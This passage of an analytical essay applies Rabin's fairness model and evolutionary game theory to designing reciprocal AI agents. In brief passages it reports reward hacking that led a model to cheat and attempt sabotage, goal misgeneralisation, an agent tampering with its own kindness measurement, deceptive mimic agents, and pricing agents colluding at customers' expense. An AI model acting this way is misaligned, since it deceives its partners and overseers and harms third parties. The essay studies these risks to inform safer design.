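Reciprocity can also fail when the payoffs are hidden. In *Information in Ultimatum Games*, Croson (1995) varied whether responders knew how much money they were offered, what share of the total it was, or both. Responders who did not know the total accepted substantially lower amounts. An agent negotiating for a seller has the same reason to keep the seller's margins private.

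One remedy is to let agents check each other's options, for example by publishing each agent's permissions. Another is to put a weight, a, on unconditional altruism, as Rabin suggests. With θ = 1 and a above X, the agent leaves the second can for a partner it expects to share, whatever the value of r, so it doesn't need to know whether the partner had a choice.

### Beliefs that are wrong or missing

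A fairness equilibrium requires correct beliefs, which two agents that have just met may not have. If the first expects sharing and the second expects grabbing, the first shares and the second grabs. Each makes its best reply to its beliefs, but the outcome is not part of any equilibrium of the game, and the first agent gets no soup and a utility of −0.75.

Second-order beliefs can determine whether a responder accepts an offer, though they have no effect on kindness in the grabbing game. In Dhaene and Bouckaert's €10 ultimatum game, a responder with a sensitivity of Y = 0.3 who is offered €3 accepts if they think the proposer expected acceptance, because rejection is then worth 2.1. If they think the proposer expected rejection, rejection is worth 5.25, so they reject the offer and both players get nothing.

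An ordinary reward function has no place for such guesses, because it depends only on states and actions. A designer has to replace beliefs about intentions with something a program can calculate. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, use the partner's recent record. Their agents average the partner's cooperation over the last k periods and respond to x, its deviation from a baseline. The response has the form

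T × ρ × tanh(κx),

where T is trust in the partner, ρ measures how strongly the agent reciprocates, and κ sets how quickly the response grows with the deviation. The tanh function keeps the response within fixed limits, much as Rabin's bounds on kindness do.

Suppose the baseline is sharing half the time and a partner has shared in four of the last five rounds. The deviation is 0.3, so with T, ρ and κ all at 1 the response is about +0.29. A partner that tried to grab in all five rounds but failed in four because of a software fault would get the same response. Trust also recovers slowly after a mistake, since in Pant and Yu's model violations erode it about three times as fast as cooperation builds it.

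Pant and Yu simulated 15,625 combinations of settings. Cooperation emerged in 97.5 per cent of them, agents punished defection in all of them, and forgiveness appeared in 87.9 per cent. The model also met 43 of 51 criteria drawn from the history of Apple's App Store. These results are good evidence that agents can reciprocate observed behaviour without modelling beliefs, but they do not cover cases where the same behaviour has different causes.

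### Telling intentions from outcomes

In *Testing Theories of Fairness*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000) let dice make some of the choices to measure how much intentions matter to people when outcomes are held constant. Players A and B each started with 12 points. A could take up to 6 points from B or give B up to 6, and the experimenters tripled any gift. B could then transfer up to 18 points to A as a reward, or spend up to 6 points on punishment, each of which took three points from A. Before learning A's move, B had to state a response to every possible move.

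In one version, 33 players in role A made their own choices. In the other, an experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice in front of each of the 23 players in role B to set A's move. The researchers matched the odds to people's choices in an earlier experiment, so B had no reason to expect a less fair move from the dice than from a person. The table shows B's average effect on A's payoff.

| A's move | Response when A chose | Response when dice chose |
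|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 | −8.09 | −1.43 |
| Takes 3 | −4.70 | −2.26 |
| Does nothing | −0.88 | −0.78 |
| Gives 2 | +1.73 | −0.39 |
| Gives 4 | +4.58 | +1.65 |
| Gives 6 | +6.55 | +1.39 |

Across all moves, one extra point from A raised B's response by about 1.2 points when A chose the move and 0.3 when dice determined it. Thirty per cent of the players in role B never rewarded or punished moves determined by dice, whereas every player in that role responded at least once when A chose. Rabin's model explains the large difference between the two versions, but it predicts no response to dice. The small response to dice was only weakly statistically significant, and it fits models that also account for outcomes, such as Falk and Fischbacher's.

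Earlier evidence was less clear. Sally Blount's 1995 ultimatum experiment found that intentions affected how people responded to unfair treatment, and Falk and colleagues credit it with keeping the odds the same for human and random offers. But Blount's subjects in the human condition decided as both proposer and responder, while those facing a random device decided only as responder. In one condition, Blount also told subjects that their proposers were human when the experimenters had made the offers. Several other studies found little or no effect of intentions on people's willingness to return kindness, the half of reciprocity that sharing in the grabbing game depends on. Falk and colleagues suspect that the kind and less kind options in some of those studies were too similar.

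The alternatives to an offer can also matter less to responders when a coin flip decides which offer they get. In an experiment in *Fairness overrides reputation*, 45 psychology students responded to splits of 8 for the proposer and 2 for themselves, knowing that a coin flip had chosen between this split and one alternative. Their rejection rates differed only weakly across four alternatives. When the alternative was an even split, they rejected the unequal one significantly less often than students who knew that the proposer had chosen it.

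Learned agents sometimes act at random to explore, so a grab may not be intended. Suppose 90 per cent of agents mean to share and 10 per cent mean to grab, but all of them choose between the two at random a fifth of the time. An agent that means to share then grabs in one round out of ten, and one that means to grab does so in nine out of ten. Half of all grabs therefore come from agents that meant to share. After seeing a single grab, an agent using these figures estimates a 50 per cent chance of sharing next time. This is below its tipping point of 70 per cent, so it grabs back. One later share raises its estimate to 82 per cent and restores cooperation. At the start of training, every move is random, so a program that scores each shared can as kindness is counting actions that had no intent behind them.

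### How people treat machines

For people to reciprocate an AI agent's sharing, they must also see that sharing as kind. *Algorithm Exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played cooperation games with either another person or an AI agent. People expected the AI agents to be as cooperative as humans, but they returned the agents' cooperation less and exploited them more.

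The tipping point shows how this can happen without any mistrust. Suppose a person expects a partner to share with a probability of 80 per cent, whether the partner is human or artificial. With X = 0.2, sharing is worthwhile only if θ is at least 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. Someone whose θ is 1 towards people and 0.5 towards machines shares with a person and takes both cans from a machine. Making the machine more reliably generous helps only a little, because θ must be at least 0.4 even if the person is certain that the machine will share.

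Whether people reciprocate an artificial agent's cooperation may depend on culture. *Human Cooperation with Artificial Agents Varies across Countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) found that people in the United States exploited artificial agents more than they exploited humans, while people in Japan treated the two about equally.

Repeated interactions also look more promising than single ones. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, cite an experiment in which players with a fixed cooperative strategy stabilised cooperation among more self-interested people in repeated games. They also warn that similar behaviour in humans and machines need not come from similar reasoning, which is a problem for an agent that infers intentions from human examples. A person who leaves a can has usually decided to give something up, while a language model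 may leave it because of an instruction in its prompt.

### Cheap favours, friendly messages and excuses

A partner must look kind to exploit a reciprocal agent, but looking kind may take a much smaller sacrifice than being kind. Rabin divides kindness by the range of possible payoffs, so a tiny favour can score as highly as a large one. Suppose a partner earns a kindness score of +1/2 by leaving the agent something worth 0.01 that the partner could have taken. If the agent carries that estimate into a game over a can worth 0.4, it shares, because it will give up anything worth at most θ/2 = 0.5 for a partner that kind. The partner then grabs the can, gaining 0.4 after giving up 0.01.

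Rabin's model avoids this trap by judging each game separately, but an agent that learns about partners over time has to keep some record from one game to the next. Measuring kindness in units of payoff, as Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger do, makes the trick far harder to pull off. The first favour then has a kindness of only 0.005, and the agent would repay it with a can only if its sensitivity Y were at least 200. The Reciprocator's running balance has a similar advantage because it records influence in units of reward.

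A partner can win cooperation while giving up even less by sending friendly messages. If "I'll leave you one" raises an agent's estimate of the chance that its partner will share from 60 to 80 per cent, that may pass the threshold at which the agent shares, and it then leaves a can for a partner that has given it nothing. Many of the language models in El Mir and colleagues' experiment stopped cooperating after one broken promise, but one is enough for a partner that never meets the same agent twice. Agents can guard against this by giving little weight to statements that the speaker could profit from making whether or not they are true.

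Agents can also exploit reciprocity by making excuses. Falk and colleagues note that politicians and business leaders often insist "there is no alternative", since nobody can blame them for an unfair outcome if they had no choice. An AI agent could similarly claim that its owner's instructions require it to grab. If its partner believes this, the kindness of the grab rises from −1/2 to zero. The partner still grabs in return to get the soup, but it no longer has a reason to sacrifice any of its payoff for further revenge.

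### A reward for kindness is not yet a preference for it

Rabin's players choose according to their own utility function. Training selects a policy that scored well on a reward function, and several policies may score the same. If every training partner shares, an agent that always shares earns 0.95 per round, the same as an agent that shares with these partners but would grab from a grabber.

Adding a few grabbers to the training set does not help much. Suppose a fraction q of the partners share and the agent can tell in advance which ones will. A reciprocal policy then outscores unconditional sharing by

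(1 − q)(X + θ/2)

per round. If 99 per cent of partners share, the difference is 0.007, against an average reward of about 0.94. A learning algorithm could easily miss it.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, just as reciprocity and unconditional sharing earn the same reward when all the other agents share.

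MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a large language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat and began attempting sabotage in other settings. Further training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A model that has learned to sound fair in conversation may likewise show little of that fairness when it negotiates.

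Varied tests can at least show which policy the training has produced:

| Test (θ = 1) | Reciprocal agent | Agent that always shares | Agent that copies its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner chooses to share, X = 0.2 | shares | shares | shares |
| Partner chooses to grab, X = 0.2 | grabs | shares | grabs |
| Partner cannot grab, X = 0.2 | grabs | shares | shares |
| Partner chooses to share, X = 0.8 | grabs | shares | shares |

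Reciprocity and copying differ only in the last two rows. A designer might well prefer the copying agent, which does not exploit a partner that cannot grab, but training on the first two rows alone does not determine which agent will emerge.

A learned agent may also be able to raise its reward by changing its estimate of how kind its partner is, for example by steering what its kindness-measuring program observes. Rabin's players cannot change this estimate, which is the only reason the "1 +" in his formula leaves their behaviour unchanged. If the partner grabs and the agent measures this correctly, the agent does best by grabbing too and gets 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05. If the program wrongly scores the partner as a sharer, the agent can share, lose both cans and still get a reward of 0.75, so training would favour whatever keeps the estimate wrong.

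Leaving out the "1 +" removes this temptation here. An agent that measures correctly and grabs then earns 0.45, while one that uses the mistaken estimate earns at most 0.25. However, mutual grabbing then earns as much as mutual sharing. It is safer to prevent the agent from altering the measurement.

### Different ideas of a fair share

Rabin assumes that both players judge kindness by the same standard, though he reports that most of his results hold if their standards differ. But different standards can greatly change the stake at which two particular agents will share.

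In the grabbing game, Rabin puts the equitable payoff halfway between the least and the most that a player could get. Let s be the point an agent uses instead, where 0 is the least and 1 the most. A partner that shares then has a kindness of 1 − s in the agent's eyes, and one that grabs has a kindness of −s. The agent shares when the chance that its partner will share is at least

p* = s + X/θ.

At s = 1/2, the tipping point is 0.7, as before. At s = 0.9, an agent's standard entitles it to nearly everything, so its tipping point is 1.1 and it never shares. Mutual sharing is then impossible, even if its partner has a moderate standard.

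Lowering the standard to s = 0.25 reduces the tipping point to 0.45, so a population that starts with an even mix of sharers and grabbers moves towards sharing. The agent also never shares with a known grabber at any positive stake, whereas an unconditional altruist might.

Modest agents get a smaller share when they bargain. In Rabin's monopoly example, with a surplus of 0.5, a buyer with s = 0.5 refuses to let the seller take more than half of the surplus, while a buyer with s = 0.25 lets the seller take up to two thirds.

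Standards also shift with experience. Rabin notes that people judge a firm's prices partly by what it charged before. An agent that is used to taking both cans might start to see one can as a loss, so its s would gradually rise and its partner's sharing would seem less and less kind. Two agents with identical code but different histories could then disagree about whether an even split is fair.

The choice of units can also change whether an agent shares. If a designer records payoffs in cents instead of dollars, Rabin's kindness values stay the same but the material payoffs become 100 times as large. An agent with θ = 1 shares a can worth 0.2 dollars but grabs the same can when its reward function lists it as 20 cents. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula has the opposite effect. With Y = 1, their agents share only if X is at least 2, so they grab when the designer counts in dollars and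 can share when the designer counts in cents. Training software that automatically rescales the material reward would cause the same problem unless it also adjusted the weight on kindness. Language models do not avoid the problem, because their cooperation can change with the scale of the payoffs in a prompt.

### Groups of more than two

Rabin's model has only two players. He expects problems in larger groups when a player feels friendly towards some members and hostile towards others but has to treat them all alike. For example, a player who gives to a public good rewards the free-riders along with the contributors, and withholding punishes both.

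Suppose each agent in a group of six makes a single choice, either leaving something for all the others or grabbing it, and responds to the average kindness of the other five. At X = 0.2, a reciprocal agent still shares only if at least 70 per cent of the others do. With one permanent grabber in the group, each reciprocal agent sees four sharers among the other five, or 80 per cent, and keeps sharing. With two permanent grabbers, each sees only three, or 60 per cent. All four reciprocal agents then grab, even though each had seen the other three sharing.

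The simplest remedy is to let agents aim their responses at individuals, for example by sharing through separate pairwise exchanges or by fining particular offenders. Another is to use reputations. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, study a large population that meets in random groups of three to play a public-goods game. Everyone has a good or bad reputation, and players use these reputations to decide whether to contribute. An observer then updates each player's reputation under a norm shared by the whole population. Players sometimes fail to contribute by mistake, and observers sometimes assign the wrong reputation.

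The researchers looked for combinations of a norm and a strategy that no rival strategy could invade. The 128 most robust combinations share the simple rule "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player contributes if both of the others have good reputations, and a player in good standing withholds if exactly one of them has a bad reputation. Withholding also hurts the innocent third player, but it counts as justified under the norm, so the player who withholds keeps a good reputation. These combinations sustain more than 90 per cent of the highest possible gain.

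So punishing cooperators along with a free-rider need not destroy cooperation, provided everyone agrees on the reason for the punishment. But the rule leads to a greater loss of cooperation in larger groups. If 5 per cent of players have bad reputations, a player's co-players all have good reputations 90 per cent of the time in a group of three, 63 per cent in a group of ten, and 38 per cent in a group of twenty. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in groups of four, where the loss is still small.

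The rule also depends on cooperation increasing the total. When the group fund doubled contributions, 656 combinations were stable. With a multiplier of 1.1, only the 128 remained stable, and with 1.02 only 24 did. The plain grabbing game corresponds to a multiplier of 1, where cooperation adds nothing to the total.

Reputations can also collapse. With two players, the share of good reputations settles at the same level whatever the starting point. In groups of three, 12 of the 128 combinations have a tipping point, below which nearly everyone ends up with a bad reputation. This happens when players in bad standing have little or no chance to recover and observers wrongly label players bad much more often than they wrongly label them good. Wei and colleagues recommend norms that allow second chances and limit false accusations.

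The researchers also asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, to judge moves in the three-player game, with 50 runs for each situation. Given only the basic facts, the models approved of nearly all contributions and disapproved of nearly all refusals. When told that refusing could sometimes protect cooperation, they more often accepted a refusal to help two players with bad reputations. They seldom accepted a refusal when only one of the two had a bad reputation, which is the case the stable norms depend on. If such a model assigned reputations in a group of agents, an agent that followed "one bad, halt" would usually lose its good reputation for punishing a free-rider.

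## Would a designer choose reciprocity when other agents may lack it?

In the plain grabbing game, two people get one can each whether their agents both share or both grab. Sharing Pareto-dominates grabbing only in the agents' own utility, where the gap is θ, the reciprocity weight the designer chose. A designer therefore has to decide whether that utility matters before asking how other designers will respond.

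### Whose welfare the extra utility measures

When the agents are people, Rabin thinks economists should judge social welfare by the full utility function, including fairness, because someone who is treated unkindly in an exchange is worse off even if the goods went to the right person. With X = 0.2 and θ = 1, each shopper has a utility of 0.95 after sharing and −0.05 after grabbing, and the difference of 1 equals the value of five cans.

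The designer of an artificial agent sets θ. Doubling it doubles the gain from sharing without giving anyone more soup. The gain also depends on the "1 +" in Rabin's formula, which does not affect what an agent does within a game.

The "1 +" does affect behaviour if an agent can choose its partners, and it then works against the agent's owner. With θ = 1, the agent would give up goods worth as much as 1 to move from a meeting where both sides grab to one where both share. The owner gets a can worth 0.2 in either meeting, so the owner could lose five cans and gain nothing. A designer who keeps the term should at least leave it out of the agent's choice of partners.

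The objection loses force if such agents have welfare of their own and their utility tracks it. Showing this would take a separate argument, since a reward is primarily a signal for adjusting a policy. If it were true, the designer would also have a reason for caution. Compared with an agent that is indifferent to kindness, a reciprocal agent is better off by 3θ/4 when both share and worse off by θ/4 when both grab. Pairs would therefore have to share more than a quarter of the time for reciprocity to make them better off on average. The designer cannot take this for granted, because by Rabin's theorem every game has an equilibrium without kindness.

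Whether feelings about others belong in social welfare is disputed even for people. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), John Harsanyi argued that a utilitarian should ignore preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, however strong they are. Rabin's formula shows how much depends on this, because it adds up separate terms for the cans, the effect of being treated well or badly, and the satisfaction of responding in kind. When both players grab, that satisfaction is the pleasure of revenge, worth θ/4.

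| What counts towards welfare | Both share | Both grab | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cans only | X | X | 0 |
| Cans and how one is treated | X + θ/2 | X − θ/2 | θ |
| Everything (Rabin's view) | X + 3θ/4 | X − θ/4 | θ |
| Everything except revenge | X + 3θ/4 | X − θ/2 | 5θ/4 |
| Everything except revenge and resentment | X + 3θ/4 | X | 3θ/4 |

Harsanyi's list suggests using the last row, where sharing is still better. But one can also object to counting the friendly feelings. The total already includes the can that the other person receives, so adding the giver's satisfaction counts the same kind act twice. It would also give someone with many well-wishers more weight in the total than someone with none. Accepting this objection fully means returning to the first row, where the gap is zero.

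The wasteful grabbing game avoids the dispute over the welfare of machines, because mutual grabbing leaves each person worse off by k than sharing does. The examples below use X = 0.2, k = 0.1 and θ = 1 unless stated otherwise. With these numbers, sharing doubles what each person receives, from 0.1 to 0.2.

### A game between designers

Suppose each designer cares only about what their client gets, and builds either a reciprocal agent or a payoff-maximiser. The agents then meet at random and play once. Suppose also that reciprocal agents coordinate on sharing when they recognise each other, and are optimistic enough to share with strangers when they cannot tell who is who.

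| Pairing | If types are visible | If types are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two reciprocal agents | X each | X each |
| One of each | X − k each | 0 for the reciprocal agent, 2X for the payoff-maximiser |
| Two payoff-maximisers | X − k each | X − k each |

If types are visible, a designer never loses by choosing reciprocity. A reciprocal agent does as well as a payoff-maximiser against payoff-maximisers, and better by k against other reciprocal agents. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, a preference in general affects its holder directly, through the holder's own choices, and indirectly, through others' responses. Here the direct effect is a loss of X, the second can, which a reciprocal agent leaves for a sharer. The indirect effect is a gain of X + k, because the partner shares instead of grabbing. The net gain is k, which is zero in the plain game.

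This advantage is small while reciprocal agents are rare. If they make up a fraction r of the population, each earns rk more per meeting than a payoff-maximiser. If running reciprocity lowers an agent's payoff by 0.01 per meeting, it brings a net benefit only once at least a tenth of all agents are reciprocal. A market where everyone uses payoff-maximisers can therefore stay that way even though every client would be better off if all designers switched.

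If types are hidden, the designers face the same payoffs as in the wasteful grabbing game, with "build a payoff-maximiser" in place of "grab". Building a payoff-maximiser is therefore dominant, so the kindness term has only moved the dilemma from the agents to their designers.

The damage would be hard to notice at first. When 80 per cent of agents are reciprocal and share with everyone, their clients average 0.16 per meeting and the payoff-maximisers' clients 0.34. The overall average is 0.196, almost as high as in a population of sharers, because a grabbed can still goes to someone. But clients will switch to the agents that earn more. Once the reciprocal share falls below the tipping point, which is 67 per cent here, the remaining reciprocal agents no longer expect enough kindness and start grabbing too. The average then falls to 0.1. Clients also stop having a reason to leave reciprocal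 agents, since all agents now act the same way, so a market could end up with 60 per cent of its agents built to reciprocate and none of them sharing.

Most real cases will lie between these extremes. Suppose a reciprocal agent recognises a payoff-maximiser with probability v, never mistakes a reciprocal partner for one, and shares unless it has recognised a payoff-maximiser. The table shows what clients earn per meeting when 80 per cent of agents are reciprocal.

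| Chance of recognising a payoff-maximiser | Reciprocal agent's client | Payoff-maximiser's client |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 0.340 |
| 0.5 | 0.170 | 0.220 |
| 0.8 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.100 |

In a population made up almost entirely of reciprocal agents, an occasional payoff-maximiser gains nothing if

v ≥ X/(X + k).

The discount factor has to reach this same threshold under grim trigger, because grabbing a second can brings the same gain in both cases and a grab in return causes the same loss. With X = 0.2 and k = 0.1, the agents have to recognise two out of every three payoff-maximisers. In the plain game the threshold is 1, so even perfect recognition only makes the two designs equally good.

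### What the theory of evolving preferences adds

Economists have studied this question for more than 30 years using the indirect evolutionary approach. In these models, people act on their preferences, but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. A survey by Alger and Weibull (2018), *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, traces the approach to Güth and Yaari (1992), who found that reciprocity was evolutionarily stable in a simple two-player game in which the players knew each other's preferences. A preference is stable if its holders earn more than any small group of newcomers with a different preference. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, similarly found that people with an urge to return harm can do better materially, even though retaliation comes too late to prevent the damage.

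Alger and Weibull conclude that evolution favours material self-interest only if preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed, so that rare newcomers almost never meet their own kind. If players know each other's preferences, self-interest is unstable in virtually all games. The plain grabbing game is an exception, because a few agents whose reciprocity is visible and who share with each other earn exactly what everyone else earns, so they have no advantage that would help them spread. They do have an advantage if k is above zero.

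Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) showed, for games with finitely many options, that if players observe each other's preferences with high enough probability, only efficient outcomes, those with the highest total payoff, can be stable. This is because newcomers who recognise each other can play efficiently among themselves, copy everyone else's behaviour the rest of the time, and so earn more than the others. The result is encouraging for a designer because it suggests that agents with visible preferences need not stay stuck in mutual grabbing. But an efficient outcome can be unfair, since the total payoff in the wasteful grabbing game is also highest when one player takes both cans.

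While reciprocal agents are rare, their effect on welfare depends on how they treat selfish agents. *Preference Evolution and Reciprocity* (Sethi and Somanathan, 1999) studies preferences that put a negative weight on the payoffs of selfish agents, or materialists, and a positive weight on those of people who are altruistic enough. In a class of games, such preferences can invade a population of materialists. They lower efficiency while they are rare, because reciprocal agents mostly meet people they want to hurt, and raise it once they are widespread. In the wasteful grabbing game, a rare reciprocal agent does no extra damage, because its partner would grab anyway and it would grab back, just as a materialist would. Where agents can sabotage each other, the first reciprocal agents would cause harmful conflict well before they brought any benefits. *Reciprocity, Materialism and Welfare* reports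 that in bargaining, reciprocal preferences that avoid conflict can survive if players know enough about their opponents. Depending on where the population starts, however, evolution can leave people better or worse off than if everyone were a materialist.

*The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model* shows how reciprocity can evolve even when nobody can observe preferences. In the model, people form random groups and adjust their behaviour to what they find there. A taste for rewarding kindness can invade a selfish population, but it survives only alongside self-interest. Its presence then helps people who like to punish crowd out everyone else. Agents that work for a long time in fixed teams might resemble these groups more than they resemble two shoppers. That would worry a designer who wanted agents to reward kindness, because the model predicts that a taste for punishment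 will replace the taste for rewarding kindness.

### Why visible preferences are easy to fake

A reputation for kindness attracts imitators, which send the signals of a reciprocal agent, get the other can and give nothing in return. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models the ability to deceive as evolving together with preferences. Players give up some payoff to become more sophisticated, which lets them fool less sophisticated players some of the time. An efficient outcome that is not already an equilibrium for selfish players is stable only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception, which is the payoff given up for the extra sophistication divided by the probability that the deception works.

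The theorem excludes games with exact ties between payoffs, such as the grabbing game, but the same arithmetic applies. A mimic gains 0.2 each time it fools a sharer. If mimicry lowers its payoff by 0.05 per meeting and works a fifth of the time, the mimic gives up 0.25 for each success and is worse off overall. If mimicry works half the time, the mimic gives up only 0.1 for each success and is better off.

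Software makes this condition harder to meet. A person who wants to seem trustworthy has to keep up the act at every meeting, but once someone has written a convincing mimic, copying it takes almost no effort. As the effort per meeting falls towards zero, the highest stake at which sharing is stable falls too. An owner can also change an agent after others have inspected it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that humans will reprogram their agents' preferences, and that agents will alter their own if a different preference would serve their present goals better. A partner therefore needs to verify the program that will make this particular choice, because an earlier description may be out of date.

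There is some infrastructure for this. The Agent2Agent Protocol, an emerging standard, requires each agent to publish a card that gives its provider, version and capabilities. The card does not certify how the agent will behave, as Ao and Wu (2026) point out in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*.

The temptation to misdescribe an agent comes from the people it works for. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes the "vertical" problem of making a machine serve its owner from the "horizontal" problem of getting several owners to cooperate, and warns that conflicting interests give agents a reason to misrepresent their preferences. Reciprocity eases the horizontal problem but worsens the vertical one. When a reciprocal agent leaves a can for a sharer, its owner would be better off at that moment with an agent that grabbed it.

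### Competition and the agent that can only cooperate

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects selfish agents to prevail under competition. Companies will copy whichever agents perform best, and weakly constrained agents will tend to do better than strongly constrained ones because they have more options. Even if some developers build altruistic agents, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. The designers' game supports this argument when types are hidden, but not when they are visible, because an agent that has given up the option of cheating its own kind then gets better treatment from them.

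Ao and Wu also reach a gloomy conclusion, by assuming that the constraint is visible. In their model, people play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who get a bonus, b, from mutual cooperation. People can't see which type they are facing, but they can see whether the other side uses a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one. When the other side uses a moral AI, a conditional cooperator knows that cooperation is safe and cooperates too, while a selfish person defects.

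The wasteful grabbing game fits this model because its payoffs are ranked in the same order as the model's. With b = 0.5, a conditional cooperator behaves like Rabin's agent at θ = 1 but without the wish to punish. Without any AI, conditional cooperators share if they make up at least 25 per cent of the population. At 20 per cent, everyone grabs. Making a moral AI available changes this. Solving the model with these numbers gives an equilibrium in which a third of the conditional cooperators adopt it. These adopters get only 0.04 per meeting, because selfish people keep taking both cans. Conditional cooperators who keep an unconstrained AI get about 0.11, and selfish people get 0.12.

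Total payoffs have gone up, but the selfish gain most. As preferences with higher payoffs spread, conditional cooperators become rarer. Once they make up less than about 14 per cent of the population, nobody wants the moral AI any more. Ao and Wu call the technology self-liquidating. They assume that the preferences that bring material success spread. This may happen only slowly among people, but companies choosing between agents can switch to the more successful ones within a quarter.

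Extensions of the model change how far cooperators decline. If people can see the other side's AI only some of the time, the moral AI loses its appeal sooner, so selection against cooperators stops earlier. If the moral AI's constraint occasionally fails and lets its user defect, the AI becomes more attractive, people use it for longer, and cooperators decline further. If people can refuse to deal with someone after seeing their AI, in one equilibrium everybody adopts the moral AI and turns away anyone without it. Cooperative and selfish people then earn the same and cooperators stop declining, although other equilibria still favour the selfish.

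The comparison favours making an agent visibly reciprocal rather than visibly cooperative with everybody. Other agents can exploit a visible promise to cooperate unconditionally, as happened to Morri and colleagues' always-cooperative learner. A visibly reciprocal agent promises to share only with partners that share, so a payoff-maximiser gains nothing extra by recognising it.

A designer might also do better to drop the taste for punishment in the one-shot game. An agent that values repaying kindness but not repaying unkindness still grabs from a known grabber, because it wants the soup, but its tipping point is 25 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Rabin's agent. In the plain game with X = 0.2, the tipping point falls from 70 to 40 per cent, which is low enough for an evenly mixed population to move towards sharing. If types are hidden, though, the lower tipping point also keeps the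 agent sharing for longer while payoff-maximisers take advantage of it.

### Other ways to secure sharing

If preferences are this hard to verify, a designer might prefer a mechanism that doesn't depend on them. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed one in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. The simplest useful program shares if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise grabs. If both players submit it, each gets X. A player who submits anything else causes the other program to grab, and gets at most X − k. Payoff-maximisers can therefore share in a single meeting, without kindness or any prospect of meeting again. In the plain game, without programs, sharing is also an equilibrium, but a player who stops sharing still gets X and so loses nothing.

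Sharing only with exact copies is fragile, because one extra space in the code is enough to stop two programs from sharing. Later designs respond to what the other program does. One shares if it can find a proof that its partner will share with it, and two such programs share with each other. Another shares unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the partner's program and copies its choice.

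The copying program works well in a standard prisoner's dilemma but leaves a small incentive to grab in the grabbing game. A partner that grabs with probability g gains εgX on average and loses (1 − ε)kg². With ε = 0.05, a program that always grabs gets 0.115 instead of 0.2, but one that grabs a twentieth of the time gains about 0.0003. As with tit-for-tat in the repeated game, an occasional grab is advantageous because nothing is wasted unless both sides grab at once. In the plain game, where k is zero, always grabbing beats the copying program by εX.

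Unlike reciprocity, all these programs need access to the partner's real code and assurance that this code will run. It is easy to check that two language models are identical, but far harder to prove whether a large network will share a can of soup or grab it.

A binding agreement needs someone who can detect a breach and enforce the terms, but it doesn't need readable code or kindness. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) gives a general analysis of a related approach, in which players authorise a common intermediary to choose for all of them. Players reject the intermediary if they could guarantee themselves more by acting alone. The paper proves that this leads to a single predictable outcome only in a narrow class of games, where one combination of actions is uniquely best for the group and each player can secure their part of it unaided.

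The wasteful grabbing game is not in that class. Either player can guarantee 0.1 by grabbing, and the two cans are worth 0.4 together. The players would therefore accept an intermediary that gave one of them 0.3 on average and the other 0.1. The intermediary prevents the waste but decides who benefits. When reciprocal agents share, they split the cans evenly without an intermediary.

Reputation needs lasting identities, honest records and enough future business to make a good name worth keeping. Language models do respond to it. *SODE* (2026) ran 1,000 trials across the models in each of two families, instruction-tuned and reasoning models, and found that both cooperated more with partners that had a high public score. Being observed affected the instruction-tuned models less consistently, and at some scores they cooperated more in private than in public. A bad record does little to deter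 an agent whose owner can open a new account after every grab. In the plain game, a bad record carries no penalty at all, because mutual grabbing is not a punishment there.

The bluntest method is to penalise grabbing. If every grab reduces the grabber's payoff by F, a payoff-maximiser shares with a sharer when F is at least X and with a grabber when F is at least X − k. With a penalty between X − k and X, it therefore shares with grabbers but grabs from sharers. Any penalty above X makes sharing dominant in both versions of the game, so there is no tipping point. If the authority catches only half of all grabs, the penalty has to be twice as high. Even a penalty too small to change a payoff-maximiser's behaviour helps reciprocal agents by lowering their tipping point, from 67 to 61 per cent when F = 0.05.

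| Method | What it needs that reciprocity does not | Can it sustain sharing in the plain game? |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that share with exact copies | Readable code, and assurance that it is the code that runs | Yes, but a player loses nothing by leaving |
| Binding agreement | An enforcer that can detect a breach | Yes, but neither side gains by signing |
| Reputation | Lasting identities, honest records and future dealings | No |
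| Penalty above X | An authority that detects grabs and collects | Yes |

Reciprocity needs less outside infrastructure than any of these, but it requires confidence about strangers' motives, which is the hardest thing to establish in an open market. A single company that builds all the agents can guarantee their motives, but it could just as easily instruct every agent to share. The case for reciprocity is therefore strongest between these extremes, where several designers can verify each other's agents but have no common authority to write contracts or collect fines.

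### When sharing harms someone else

So far, the outcome has mattered only to the two shoppers. The wasteful grabbing game also describes two shops that each decide whether to keep the price of soup high or undercut the other. If both keep it high, each earns X. If only one undercuts, it takes the other's customers and earns 2X. If both undercut, each earns X − k. Here k is money that customers save instead of waste, so two agents that "share" this market are colluding at the customers' expense.

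They could not detect the difference using Rabin's kindness function, because it measures what each player does for the other, and the customers are not players. A shop that keeps its price high has a kindness of +1/2 towards its rival, and a reciprocal rival will want to be kind in return.

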